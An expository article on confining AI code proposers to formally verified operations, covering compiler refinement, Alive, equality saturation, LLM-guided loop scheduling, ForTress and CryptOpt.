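# Restricting AI systems to verified operations: methods, guarantees and limits

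## What it means to restrict an AI system to verified operations

Restricting an AI system to verified operations means letting it change a program, use a computer or steer a machine only in ways that someone has proved acceptable beforehand, or that ordinary software checks or contains. The assurance comes from the surrounding software, which is smaller than the AI system and has one well-defined job. The AI system itself stays as unpredictable as before. Most of the ideas come from work on compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* dates the first published proof of a compiler's correctness to 1967. That proof covered only arithmetic expressions.

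Large language models (LLMs), which power today's coding assistants, come with no such proof. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fix that Anthropic's model Claude submitted for a crash in an engineer's tool. Claude rewrote a recursive function that seemed to be the cause. The tool stopped crashing, but it also stopped producing output. The crash had actually come from two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

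### One rewrite, two ways to use an AI system

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to speed up a program that contains the expression `x * 2`. Shifting the binary digits of x one place to the left, written `x << 1`, also doubles it and is faster on many processors. LLVM, the open-source compiler framework behind widely used C and Rust compilers, has a test that checks that it replaces a multiplication by 2 with a shift by 1.

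The AI system could write a new version of the program, replacing `x * 2` with the shift `x << 1` and making any other changes that seem to help. Or it could pick from a list of rewrites that includes this one, and leave the compiler to apply its choice. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, calls an LLM that writes the new code a translator and an LLM that picks from a list a selector.

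A translator's new program may differ from the old one anywhere, so someone has to compare the two as wholes after every attempt. With a selector, people have to check that each rewrite on the list is correct, which they can do once before the AI system runs, and that the compiler applies the rewrites faithfully. If both hold, a bad pick may make the program slow but can't make it incorrect. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a selector cannot find an optimization that nobody put on the list.

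Even a simple compiler rewrite needs a proof. LLVM can mark a multiplication or a shift with the flag `nsw` ("no signed wrap"), which allows the compiler to assume that the result fits in the available bits. LLVM turns multiplication by any power of two into a shift, and it used to copy the flag to the shift. In the bug report *InstCombine*, nunoplopes (2014) objected to this, and Majnemer gave the failing case in a commit note also headed *InstCombine*. Multiplying x = 1 by −2147483648, the smallest 32-bit signed number, gives a result that fits, but the equivalent shift of 31 places to the left moves a 1 into the sign position, which the flag forbids. A decade later, Zheng (2025), in *Drop NSW when converting shl X, BW - 1 back into mul*, fixed the same problem in the reverse rewrite, which turns the shift back into a multiplication. That rewrite failed for x = −1, because the flag permits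 the shift but the multiplication overflows.

### The terms

The *proposer* is the untrusted AI system that suggests an operation, a program or an action. In the example, it is the model that the programmer asked for a faster program. An *operation* is one step that the proposer may suggest, such as replacing `x * 2` with `x << 1` or, for a software agent, calling a tool that reads a file.

The *checker* is ordinary software that accepts or rejects what the proposer suggests. Lopes, Menendez and colleagues built one such checker, Alive, for LLVM's rewrite rules (*Practical Verification of Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, 2018). Alive translates both sides of a rule into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, which searches for an input that makes the replacement code behave incorrectly. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule passes. Otherwise, the compiler developer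 gets that input. Alive had found 23 previously unknown bugs in LLVM's rewrites by the time of that paper.

A *specification* is the formal statement of what must hold. Making a program faster is easy to specify, because the old program serves as the specification for the new one. "Fix the authentication bug", an example from Trail of Bits, has no specification until someone writes down which system it concerns and what counts as fixed.

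Two programs are *equivalent* if they give the same result on every input, under a stated definition of "result". For unsigned 32-bit numbers, `x * 2` and `x << 1` are equivalent if "result" means the returned value, because they return the same value for all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. If "result" also includes running time, they might not be equivalent, because one may take longer than the other.

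A checker is *sound* if it never accepts something wrong and *complete* if it never rejects something right. Neither property is enough on its own. In Leroy's example, a compiler that reports an error on every program counts as verified because it never produces wrong code, but it is useless. A checker that accepts everything is complete but also useless.

Finally, the *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes R2C2, a tool that takes a C program and an LLM's translation of it into Rust, and has AI agents write a proof that the Rust program does nothing the C program could not have done. The trusted base listed in the paper consists of the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant (the small core that checks each step of a proof), the definitions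 of program behaviour, the software that reads the compiled code into Rocq, a formal account of LLVM's intermediate language, and models of the library functions. It does not include the AI agents. A trusted base always includes the specification, because if the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing.

### Why compilers prove refinement

Because of undefined behaviour, compiler engineers rarely use equivalence as the standard for a rewrite. C gives no meaning to certain events, including division by zero and overflow in signed arithmetic. If one of them happens, the compiled program may do anything.

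This licence makes programs faster. The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) gives the example of `X*2/2`, which a compiler may shorten to `X` when X is signed. If X is 1,500,000,000, doubling it gives 3,000,000,000, which is more than a signed 32-bit number can hold. A processor that wraps the result round to fit gets −647,483,648 after the division, while the shortened program returns 1,500,000,000. The rewrite is still legal because the original program had no defined result for this X. Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps round by definition, so the compiler has to keep the wrapped answer. In lichtung's blog post *Why signed (x\*2)/2 folds to x but unsigned doesn't*, the Clang compiler reduces `(x*2)/2 - x` to the constant 0 for signed x but still does some computation for unsigned x.

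What compilers preserve is therefore *refinement*: the new program allows only behaviours that the old one allowed. Leroy writes S ⇓ B for "program S can run with observable behaviour B". Equivalence of a source program S and compiled code C would require, for every B,

S ⇓ B ⟺ C ⇓ B

which he calls "too strong to be usable". His replacement is

S safe ⟹ (for every B: C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

where "safe" means that S never runs into an undefined operation. The arrow between the behaviours now points one way only. Undefined behaviour is one reason for the change. Another is that C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and a compiler has to settle on one of them.

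*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the definition of refinement for LLVM into three cases. If the old function triggers undefined behaviour at once, the new function may do anything. If the old function returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value that causes undefined behaviour only when the program relies on it, the new function may return any value but must not trigger undefined behaviour. If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new function must return the same one. When the old function never triggers undefined behaviour or returns poison, refinement is the same as equivalence.

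One function can refine another without the reverse being true. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr compare a function that divides x by y with one that does the same but returns 8888 when y is zero. The second function refines the first, because division by zero had no defined result. The reverse is not a refinement, because it replaces a definite answer with an undefined one.

Refinement also resolves a complaint that Trail of Bits makes about LLMs, or at least turns it into a question about the choice of specification. Three leading models translated the C function `n + 1` into Python's `n + 1` without a warning that Python integers never overflow. By the definition above, the translation is fine because it agrees with the C function wherever the C function's behavior is defined. It goes wrong only if the developer relied on how a particular compiler handled overflow, a possibility Trail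 of Bits also raises. In that case the C standard was the wrong specification, and a flawless refinement proof would not have helped.

### Three forms of restriction

People can prove in advance that every operation is correct and let the AI system choose only among them, as in a rewrite system. The final result is then correct whichever operations the system chooses and in whatever order. This works because refinement is transitive, meaning that if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A.

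A checker can instead examine every result afterwards. This is meant to ensure that any result that passes meets the specification, however the proposer produced it. In Leroy's construction for compilers, a validator checks the output of an untrusted compiler against the source, and the output is released only if the validator returns "true". If the validator is proved sound, the combination gives guarantees as strong as those of a fully proved compiler, and the validator may be a much smaller program than the compiler. The two approaches combine well. Leroy's own compiler, CompCert, has proofs for most of its stages, but he describes using a validator for instruction scheduling.

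Engineers can instead bound the effects of the code, whatever it does, by running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or by having a gate carry out or refuse each request an agent makes to act on the world. This guarantees that harm stays within a fixed limit, but not that the code is correct, and a program in a perfect sandbox can still return wrong answers. Bounding effects is the only option when nobody can write a specification or no checker can handle the code.

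### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

An ideal checker would take any two programs and always return the right verdict, "equivalent" or "not equivalent". No such checker can exist. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write two small programs:

```
t(n):  run a on i, discard the output
       return n * n

s(n):  return n * n
```

If `a` stops on input `i`, `t` goes on to square its argument, so `t` and `s` are equivalent. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns, so the two are not equivalent. An ideal equivalence checker, given `t` and `s`, would therefore show whether `a` stops on `i` without running `a`.

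The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. The second program would loop forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if it was "loops", so either prediction would be false.

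Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result from equivalence to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others do not, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Refinement is a weaker standard than equivalence, but it is also undecidable if running forever counts as a behaviour, as it does in Leroy's definitions. In the construction above, `t` then refines `s` exactly when `a` stops.

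The theorem shows that no single checker can work for all programs, but it may still be possible to settle a particular pair. There are two ways to work within this limit.

One is to restrict the programs. Alive forbids backward jumps, which excludes loops, and by default considers numbers of at most 64 bits. Every run then ends and the number of possible inputs is finite, so a machine can in principle answer the question. In practice, the solver can still time out. Two 64-bit inputs allow 2¹²⁸ combinations, too many to check one by one, so the solver has to reason about them in bulk. Lopes and Regehr name floating-point operations, wide integer divisions and complex memory operations as common causes of time-outs in Alive2, the successor to Alive.

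The other way is to let the checker return "unknown" and treat that as a rejection. Leroy draws this conclusion for validators, which are "necessarily incomplete". The checker stays sound, but it rejects some correct results.

How many proposals a checker rejects depends partly on whether the checker or the proposer looks for the proof. Finding a proof is hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical and always ends, so the proposer can do the searching. Liao and colleagues have an LLM write proofs for the proof assistant Lean. They accept a proof only if Lean's kernel passes it, it contains no placeholder for a missing step, it adds no unusual axioms, and the theorem and the two functions are unchanged. Their tool settled 147 of 148 LLVM rewrites. Of the 30 correct rewrites with fixed number sizes and no loops, Alive2 validated 20 and timed out on the other 10. R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations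 from C to Rust correct and exposed three wrong ones, which leaves 30 without a proof or a confirmed error. These figures are encouraging for small programs. The C programs averaged 13.3 lines, and each validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A proof covers every input, provided the trusted base is correct. Alive, CompCert and R2C2 are designed to give this guarantee. A common variant covers every input up to a bound. For example, the version of Alive2 that Lopes and Regehr describe unrolls each loop once, so it cannot detect an error that appears only on the second pass.

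Some checks cover every input with a known probability of error. Suppose two programs take an input x and use only addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo a prime number p. Each program then computes a polynomial in x. If the two polynomials differ, their difference has a degree d and is zero for at most d of the p possible values of x. A checker that picks x at random and compares the outputs therefore misses the difference with probability at most d/p. For d = 2 and p = 2,147,483,647, that is less than one in a billion. Because the checker chooses x at random, this bound holds even against a hostile proposer, as long as the proposer cannot learn x before handing over the program.

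Ordinary tests cover only the inputs tested. They can look identical to the random check just described, but with ordinary tests nobody knows how the errors are spread. Shortening `x*2/2` to `x` for unsigned 32-bit numbers is wrong for every x from 2,147,483,648 upwards, which is half of all inputs, yet a test suite of everyday small numbers would never catch it. An error at a single 32-bit value is even harder to find, since a run of a million random tests would hit it only about once in 4,300 runs. Two earlier tools did not find the counterexamples to the three wrong translations that Kim and colleagues exposed. One tool used symbolic testing, which covers groups of inputs at once, and the other used checks up to a fixed bound.

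## Operations proved correct in advance, with the AI choosing the order

If people have proved every rewrite rule on a list correct, an AI system can apply rules from the list in any order without making a program wrong. This follows by a short induction.

### Why nobody has to trust the sequence

The original program is P₀. The proposer names a rule and a place in the program, and the compiler applies the rule there to produce P₁. After n such steps, the program is Pₙ. The claim is that Pₙ refines P₀ for every n and every sequence of choices.

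With no steps taken, the program is still P₀, and every program refines itself. Each step applies a proved rule, so Pₙ₊₁ refines Pₙ. If Pₙ refines P₀, then Pₙ₊₁ does too, because refinement is transitive. By induction, Pₙ refines P₀ for every n.

The proof gives the same guarantee whether the proposer chooses at random, is a careful model or is a hostile one. It does require the compiler to apply a rule only where the rule's conditions hold. It also assumes that a rule proved for a small piece of code stays correct inside a larger program. This is true as long as the rest of the program can observe the piece only through behaviour that the proof covers. Such proofs usually don't cover running time or other side channels.

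The proof doesn't guarantee progress either. A proposer could rewrite a + b as b + a and back forever, so the compiler needs a step limit.

### Approximate rules add up

The argument fails if "gives the same result" becomes "gives nearly the same result", because being nearly the same is not transitive. If each step changes the program's output by at most ε, the triangle inequality gives only

|Pₙ(x) − P₀(x)| ≤ nε

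If each step can move the output by ε = 0.001, a thousand steps can move it by 1. The error can be larger when a rule changes a value in the middle of the program. If the rule changes the value by ε and later code multiplies that value by 1,000, the output moves by 1,000ε. In general, if step i changes a value by up to εᵢ, it can move the output by up to Lᵢεᵢ, where Lᵢ is the largest factor by which the rest of the program can magnify a change made at that point.

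With approximate rules, the proposer's choices affect correctness again. A proposer that optimizes for speed will tend to introduce as much error as it can, since approximations usually save time. The compiler can restore a guarantee by keeping a running total of Lᵢεᵢ and refusing any step that would push it over a fixed limit, but someone must then prove a bound on every Lᵢ.

Some rules that are exact for real numbers are only approximate on a computer. One is that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1, but (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds 1 + 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶. The two results differ by 1, so no small ε bounds the error for all inputs.

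### How a single rule gets its proof

Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, in *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, take this rule from LLVM as an example:

(x xor −1) + C → (C − 1) − x

The operation `x xor −1` flips every bit of x, which in the usual encoding of signed numbers gives −x − 1. Adding C gives (C − 1) − x, so the rule replaces two instructions with one. Both x and C stand for arbitrary values, so one proof covers every program that contains the pattern.

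For each side of a rule, Alive works out a formula v for the value, a condition d under which the code is defined, and a condition p under which the result is not poison. The rule is correct if these three statements hold for every input:

- d(old) ⟹ d(new)
- p(old) ⟹ p(new)
- d(old) and p(old) ⟹ v(old) = v(new)

The solver then looks for an input that makes one of them false. The faulty copying of the `nsw` flag described earlier breaks the statement about p. In Alive, a flagged left shift returns poison unless shifting back gives the original number. Shifting 1 left by 31 places and back gives −1 in 32-bit signed arithmetic, so the new code returns poison where the old code did not.

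Most rules leave the width of the numbers open, and Lopes and Regehr warn in *Alive2* that a rule that is correct for 32-bit numbers may fail for 1-bit numbers. For example, replacing `x + x` with `x << 1` fails for 1-bit numbers because LLVM defines a shift only when the shift amount is smaller than the width. Alive therefore checks every width up to its 64-bit limit. One rule about shifts, with inputs of two different widths, required 2,016 checks.

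Some rules also have a precondition, for example that a certain value is a power of two. LLVM establishes such facts with separate analyses, and Alive assumes their results are correct. The analyses are therefore part of the trusted base, along with the solver and Alive itself. Relying on this base is a risk, since Alive has passed an incorrect rule at least once.

Lopes and colleagues translated more than 300 of LLVM's existing optimizations into Alive's language and found that eight were wrong. Compiler experts had written these rules for a widely used compiler. The error rate was under 3%, but the induction needs every rule on the list to be right. If each of 300 rules had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%.

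### What one wrong rule does to the rest

If one rule is wrong, the guarantee covers only the sequences that never use that rule. If the compiler records its steps, engineers can at least find the affected programs.

A faulty rule can damage even programs that don't contain the pattern it replaces, because the proposer can combine it with correct rules. Suppose a mistake lets the compiler replace 1 with 0, and the list also contains the correct rules x → x·1 and x·0 → 0. The proposer can then go from x to x·1 to x·0 to 0, and so turn any number in any program into 0. A proposer that looks for fast programs would probably find this sequence, because a program that only returns 0 runs very quickly.

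Real errors are less absurd but can be serious. The slides for *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (2015) describe a bug in GCC, another widely used C compiler. A faulty optimization could delete valid comparisons between memory addresses, and it removed some bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it reserved. The compiler was therefore creating security holes in code that had none.

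### E-graphs: keeping every version at once

An ordinary compiler overwrites the old form of an expression when it applies a rule, so the order of the rules affects the program's speed, though not its correctness. This is called the phase-ordering problem. *nncase* (2025), which describes a compiler for running LLMs, illustrates it with a calculation that contains redundant transpose operations (a transpose swaps the rows and columns of a matrix). An unlucky order of rewrites can leave the compiler with a version that it can't improve.

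The program `(x * 2) / 2` shows the problem on a small scale. Take whole numbers of unlimited size, so that overflow can't occur, and two rules:

- a * 2 → a << 1
- (a * 2) / 2 → a

If the compiler applies the shift rule first, it gets `(x << 1) / 2`. Neither rule matches this program, so the compiler never finds the best answer, `x`.

An *e-graph* avoids the problem by keeping the old form and the new one. It sorts expressions into *e-classes*, which are sets of expressions known to be equal. The members of an e-class are *e-nodes*. Each e-node is an operator whose inputs are whole e-classes instead of particular expressions. *Equality saturation* uses the e-graph as follows:

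1. Enter the program. Class A holds `x * 2` and class B holds A / 2. The variable x and the number 2 have classes of their own.
2. Apply the shift rule. It adds `x << 1` to class A and removes nothing. Since B divides the whole of class A by 2, it now stands for both `(x * 2) / 2` and `(x << 1) / 2`.
3. Apply the other rule. It still matches, because `x * 2` is still in class A. It shows that B equals x, so the two classes merge.
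4. Repeat until no rule adds anything new, at which point the e-graph is *saturated*, or until time or memory runs out.
5. Give each operator a cost and extract the cheapest expression from the class that contains the original program. Here it is x.

Whenever two classes merge, expressions that apply the same operator to them become equal too, so one merge can set off others.

An e-graph needs rules that are true equivalences because merging works in both directions. With signed 32-bit integers in C, replacing `(x * 2) / 2` with `x` is only a refinement. If an e-graph merged the two, extraction could replace the programmer's `x` with `(x * 2) / 2` and introduce an overflow.

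An AI system still has choices to make because an e-graph can grow too large to keep everything. Ten different terms can be added in 17,643,225,600 ways, counting every order and every placement of brackets. An e-graph stores all of them with only 57,002 additions, but for twenty terms it needs about 3.5 billion.

### An LLM picks the checkpoints

Peng, Ji and Xiong (2025), in *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models*, describe LGuess, a tool that uses an LLM to keep e-graphs small. Their example is to simplify (x + y)² in a number system of characteristic 2, which means that a + a = 0 for every a. The answer is x² + y². The rules allow swapping and regrouping terms, multiplying out a bracket on the left of a product, writing a square as a product or the reverse, dropping a zero and replacing a + a with 0. The task takes 13 rewrites, for example:

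```
     (x + y)²
 1   (x + y)·(x + y)                  square to product
 2   x·(x + y) + y·(x + y)            multiply out
 3   (x + y)·x + y·(x + y)            swap factors
 4   (x·x + y·x) + y·(x + y)          multiply out
 5   (x·x + y·x) + (x + y)·y          swap factors
 6   (x·x + y·x) + (x·y + y·y)        multiply out
 7   (x·x + x·y) + (x·y + y·y)        swap factors
 8   ((x·x + x·y) + x·y) + y·y        regroup
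 9   (x·x + (x·y + x·y)) + y·y        regroup
10   (x·x + 0) + y·y                  a + a = 0
11   x·x + y·y                        drop the zero
12   x² + y·y                         product to square
13   x² + y²                          product to square
```

OpenAI's model GPT-4o produced the answer but could not write a valid chain of rewrites. Plain equality saturation, which applies every matching rule everywhere in each round, found the answer after seven rounds. LGuess runs saturation briefly, has the LLM pick the expression in the e-graph that looks like the most progress, discards the rest and starts a new e-graph from that checkpoint. With only two rounds allowed per phase, the checkpoints in the example were the expressions on lines 1, 6, 10 and 13, and the e-graph filled in the steps between them.

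An e-graph holds too many expressions to show to an LLM, so LGuess learns a simple model of the LLM's preferences. The model gives each operator or variable a probability that depends on the operator above it and on whether it is that operator's first or second argument. LGuess draws an expression from the e-graph according to these probabilities and asks the LLM to compare it with the best one so far. LGuess then raises the probabilities that produced the winner and lowers those that produced the loser. In the example, a single comparison made x + y far more likely than y + x. Only three of the ten expressions in the first e-graph use x + y throughout, so the search narrowed quickly.

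If the LLM makes these comparisons badly, the chosen checkpoint may be poor but will still be correct, because every expression in the e-graph equals the original.

Peng and colleagues tested LGuess on 320 factorization tasks. They multiplied out products such as (x + y)·(x + z), scrambled the result and asked for it to be factored back into a product, with a limit of 150 seconds per task. LGuess solved 255 tasks and plain saturation solved 204. GPT-4o, writing the whole chain itself, solved only 3 because it skipped steps and used rules that were not on the list. On the 80 hardest tasks, LGuess solved 30 and plain saturation solved 2. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score probably isn't a good guide to current models. The gap between LGuess and plain saturation is more likely to last, since it comes from the growth of the e-graph.

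A newer approach moves the LLM out of the compiler. *LLM-Guided Strategy Synthesis for Scalable Equality Saturation* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents EggMind, in which an LLM writes a reusable search plan ahead of time. The plan groups the rules, sets the order in which the groups run and specifies when to prune the e-graph, but it can't change what any rule does. On programs that convert ordinary arithmetic into vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, the compiler's estimated cost for EggMind's results was 45.1% lower than for those of full equality saturation, and peak memory was 69.1% lower. The restricted search finds better programs because, in practice, the full search runs out of time or memory long before it saturates.

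### When a rule is safe only in some programs

Programs that process large arrays spend most of their time in loops, and the changes that speed up loops are correct for some programs and wrong for others. A loop that computes `a[i] = b[i] + 1` can run its iterations in any order, or all at once on different processors, but one that computes `a[i] = a[i-1] + 1` can't, because each iteration needs the previous result. People can therefore prove in advance only that such a change preserves the program's meaning when no iteration depends on another in a way the change would break. The compiler has to check this condition each time.

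Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025), in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, built ComPilot on this principle. The LLM receives a set of nested loops and a list of nine transformations, such as swapping two loops, running a loop in parallel, or tiling, which splits the work into blocks that fit into fast memory. It replies with a short command such as `comp01.Tile2D(L1, L2, 32, 32)`. A filter rejects malformed commands. The Tiramisu compiler then analyses which loop iterations depend on which and rejects any transformation that would violate a dependency. If the transformation is legal, Tiramisu applies it, and ComPilot runs the resulting code and reports the speedup or slowdown to the LLM, which tries again. Tiramisu's analysis and code generation are part of the trusted base.

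With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the LLM and 30 attempts per run, the compiler carried out 36.1% of the requests. Another 31.4% were malformed and 32.5% were illegal. On the first attempt, nearly 60% were illegal. An LLM that makes this many errors would be poor at writing optimized code itself, but it did well at proposing operations. Across 150 test cases (30 standard numerical programs in five sizes), the geometric mean speedup over the original code was 2.66 times for a single run and 3.54 times for the best of five runs. A few very large gains raised these averages. In a single run, half of the cases had a speedup of less than 1.24 times.

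Merouani and colleagues also compared ComPilot with Pluto, an established loop optimizer that uses no AI. The best of five ComPilot runs was 2.94 times faster on average, but much of this came from cases where Pluto had slowed the program down. If Pluto's changes are counted only when they help, the advantage falls to 1.78 times. Pluto did better on the largest inputs.

The most important comparison here is with an LLM that had no menu and rewrote the C code itself. The only check was whether the new code's output matched the original's on the standard input. This LLM's speedups were 14–16% lower, and it used about 5.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). Of the versions that passed the check, 17.9% gave wrong output when Merouani and colleagues ran them on random inputs. The restriction therefore improved both correctness and speed in this experiment. The experiment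 used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the speed result may not hold for stronger models, which make fewer mistakes and can use the extra freedom better.

### Letting the AI system add rules

An LLM can write some of the rules. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, gave an LLM a few examples of Python code before and after a change and asked it for a program that makes the change. When these programs altered code, the result was the expected one 95% of the time, compared with 60% when the LLM edited each piece of code directly. People can also review an LLM-written rule once instead of reviewing every edit. However, Cummins and colleagues checked the rules only against examples, so the induction argument doesn't apply.

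*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds proofs. It translates scientific software into Python from Fortran, an old language that many climate and physics programs still use. Each of its rules has a pattern to match, a guard that states when the rule applies, and the Python code to produce. An ordinary program applies the rules. When it reaches Fortran code that no rule covers, it stops and prompts an LLM for a new rule, which then goes into the library for later use.

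An LLM also tries to prove in Lean that each rule preserves meaning, or to find a counterexample. One early rule translated Fortran's rounding function `ANINT` into Python's `np.round`. The two functions agree on most inputs, and both round 1.5 to 2. But `ANINT` rounds 2.5 to 3, while `np.round` rounds it to 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. Lean confirmed the counterexample, the LLM repaired the rule, and Lean then accepted a proof that the new rounding formula is correct for every real number. Dai and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model in autumn 2026, mistranslated an average of 34.5 out of 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or a related function.

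ForTress translates from one language to another, so the induction is over the structure of the program rather than a chain of programs like P₀ to Pₙ. If the translations of `z` and `k` are correct, and the rule for powers is correct, then the translation of `z**k` is correct. The same reasoning extends outwards to whole loops. Dai and colleagues proved this composition theorem in Lean for 34 rules about expressions and seven families of statements.

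The library holds 193 rules, and its audit has 188 entries. Of those entries, 121 have a proof, 25 need a larger model of the languages or a guarantee from outside ForTress, and 42 are unfinished. For 41 of the 121, the proof needs a condition that the rule doesn't enforce. For instance, the array section `a(1:-1)` is empty in Fortran, but a Python slice with a negative end can pick out real elements. The rule for sections is therefore proved only for indices that stay inside the array.

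A finished proof still depends on two checks that only people make. Experts compare the Lean definitions of Fortran and Python with how the languages actually behave, and the Lean statement of each rule with the code that ForTress runs. If they miss a discrepancy, Lean will have proved something about a language or rule that differs from the real one. The review of the rules and their assumptions took about one person-week. The proofs also use exact arithmetic, so they don't cover floating-point rounding. ForTress relies on tests for that. Its Python output matched the Fortran output bit for bit on every benchmark test, once Dai and colleagues had controlled for memory that two of the original programs read before setting it.

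### What the rules cannot reach

The guarantee limits the proposer to programs that some sequence of rules leads to. Sometimes we can prove that no sequence leads to a particular program. In the factorization example, without the rule that a + a = 0, no sequence leads from (x + y)² to x² + y². All the remaining rules are also true for ordinary whole numbers, so such a sequence would prove that (1 + 1)² equals 1² + 1², which means 4 equals 2.

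The measurements show the same limit. Pluto beat ComPilot on a few programs, including two standard matrix factorizations, and Merouani and colleagues attribute this to Pluto's richer set of transformations. ForTress left six of 1,021 routines in Fortran because its rules and supporting software could not handle the way those routines share data.

Sorting shows how much faster an algorithm outside the permitted operations can be. Bubble sort repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. In its simplest form it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or about 500 billion for a million items. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the two. It needs about 20 million comparisons for a million items, or 25,000 times fewer.

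The kind of rules that Alive checks can't turn one into the other. Each rule replaces a few instructions with others that compute the same values, and none changes a loop or a branch, so every test in the program has the same result and every loop runs the same number of times. However many rules the proposer applies, the sort still runs its inner loop 500 billion times, although each pass may take less time. ComPilot's transformations do change loops, but they only reorder, group or parallelize the rounds, so each round still happens once.

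Bubble sort and merge sort return the same list of numbers, because a list of numbers has only one sorted order. A rule about a few instructions can't express that fact. People can instead prove that both programs sort and add a rule that replaces one entire program with the other. The AI system can then reach merge sort in one step, but only because somebody already knew about merge sort and added it to the list. For the AI system to invent the faster algorithm itself, a checker has to compare its whole program with the original, as CryptOpt's checker does for cryptographic code.

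## Checking each result against the original

In translation validation, the proposer may change a program in any way. After each attempt, a checker compares the new program with the old one. The new program replaces the old one only if the checker accepts it.

Compiler engineers use this method because whole compilers are so hard to prove correct. When Lopes and Regehr presented Alive2 in 2021, LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of C++, and they considered it impractical to prove all of it correct. Alive2 instead takes a single function and checks that its optimized version refines the original.

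### From two programs to one formula

Alive2 relies on *symbolic execution*, which means running a program on symbols such as `a` and `b` instead of actual numbers. The two short programs below adapt an example by Lopes and Regehr. Both take unsigned 32-bit numbers, and `b & 1` is the last binary digit of `b`.

```
old(a, b):                 new(a, b):
    t = a + a                  t = a + a
    if t == 0:                 if t == 0:
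        return a << 2              return 0
    return b & 1               return b & 1
```

The checker first runs `old` and stores the expression a + a for t. It can't tell whether t is 0, because a has no value, so it follows both branches and combines the outcomes into one expression: "if a + a = 0 then a << 2, else b & 1". Running `new` gives the same expression with 0 in place of a << 2. The checker then asks a solver for values of a and b that make this formula true:

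(if a + a = 0 then a << 2, else b & 1) ≠ (if a + a = 0 then 0, else b & 1)

The two sides can differ only when a + a = 0. With 32-bit numbers, this happens for a = 0 and for a = 2,147,483,648, because doubling that number gives 2³², which wraps round to 0. Shifting either number two places left gives 0, so the formula has no solution and the programs are equivalent.

If the proposer had overlooked the second value and written `return a` instead of `return 0`, the solver would produce a = 2,147,483,648 as a counterexample. No other value of a reveals the error, so random tests would almost certainly miss it.

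Alive2's real formulas are longer because they also track which values are poison and express refinement instead of equivalence. Lopes and Regehr ran the tool on LLVM's own test suite and found 47 new bugs. Some of these came from confusion about what LLVM's instructions mean. For example, the documentation was vague about how `select`, which picks one of two values, treats poison. At least five interpretations were possible, and LLVM's developers had relied on several of them in different parts of the compiler.

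### CryptOpt: a random search and a proved checker

Programmers often write heavily used cryptographic routines by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine code, because compilers produce slower code. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues automate this work in *CryptOpt* (2023), which combines a random search for fast assembly code with a checker that they proved correct.

The routines multiply and square numbers modulo a large prime, arithmetic that the cryptography behind secure web connections and Bitcoin signatures depends on. The numbers don't fit into a processor's 64-bit registers, so the code splits them into pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as in long addition by hand. It has no branches that depend on secret data, since an attacker could learn secrets from differences in running time. The finished versions are plain lists of arithmetic steps, between 51 and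 1,281 instructions long.

The original code comes from Fiat Cryptography, a framework written in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). It takes general programs that people have proved correct, adapts them to a particular prime and translates them into a simple low-level language, with a proof that the behaviour stays the same. All major web browsers use code that it generated. But a conventional compiler such as GCC or Clang still had to turn that code into machine instructions, and nobody had proved that this last step was correct.

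CryptOpt replaces the conventional compiler. It starts with a random but correct translation into assembly code, makes a random change, times both versions and keeps the new one unless it is slower. The change either moves an operation to another permitted position or implements it with a different instruction. The search tries 1,000 changes on each of 20 random starting versions and then another 180,000 on the best of them.

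One example from the paper computes Z² + (Y + Z)·X + Z. An x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers, stores the carry from an addition in a one-bit flag, which the next addition normally overwrites. The first version of the code did another addition before using the carry from the previous one, so it had to save two carries in registers and add them back later. Moving one addition one place earlier let the processor use each carry directly. A second change replaced an instruction that needed an empty carry flag with an ordinary `add`. Together, the changes shortened the code from 17 instructions to 11.

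Shorter code isn't always faster, so CryptOpt measures the speed on the actual processor. It runs the two versions repeatedly in random order and compares their median times, because noise in the measurements could otherwise lead the search to keep the slower version. Since the search needs no model of the processor, engineers can rerun it on each new processor.

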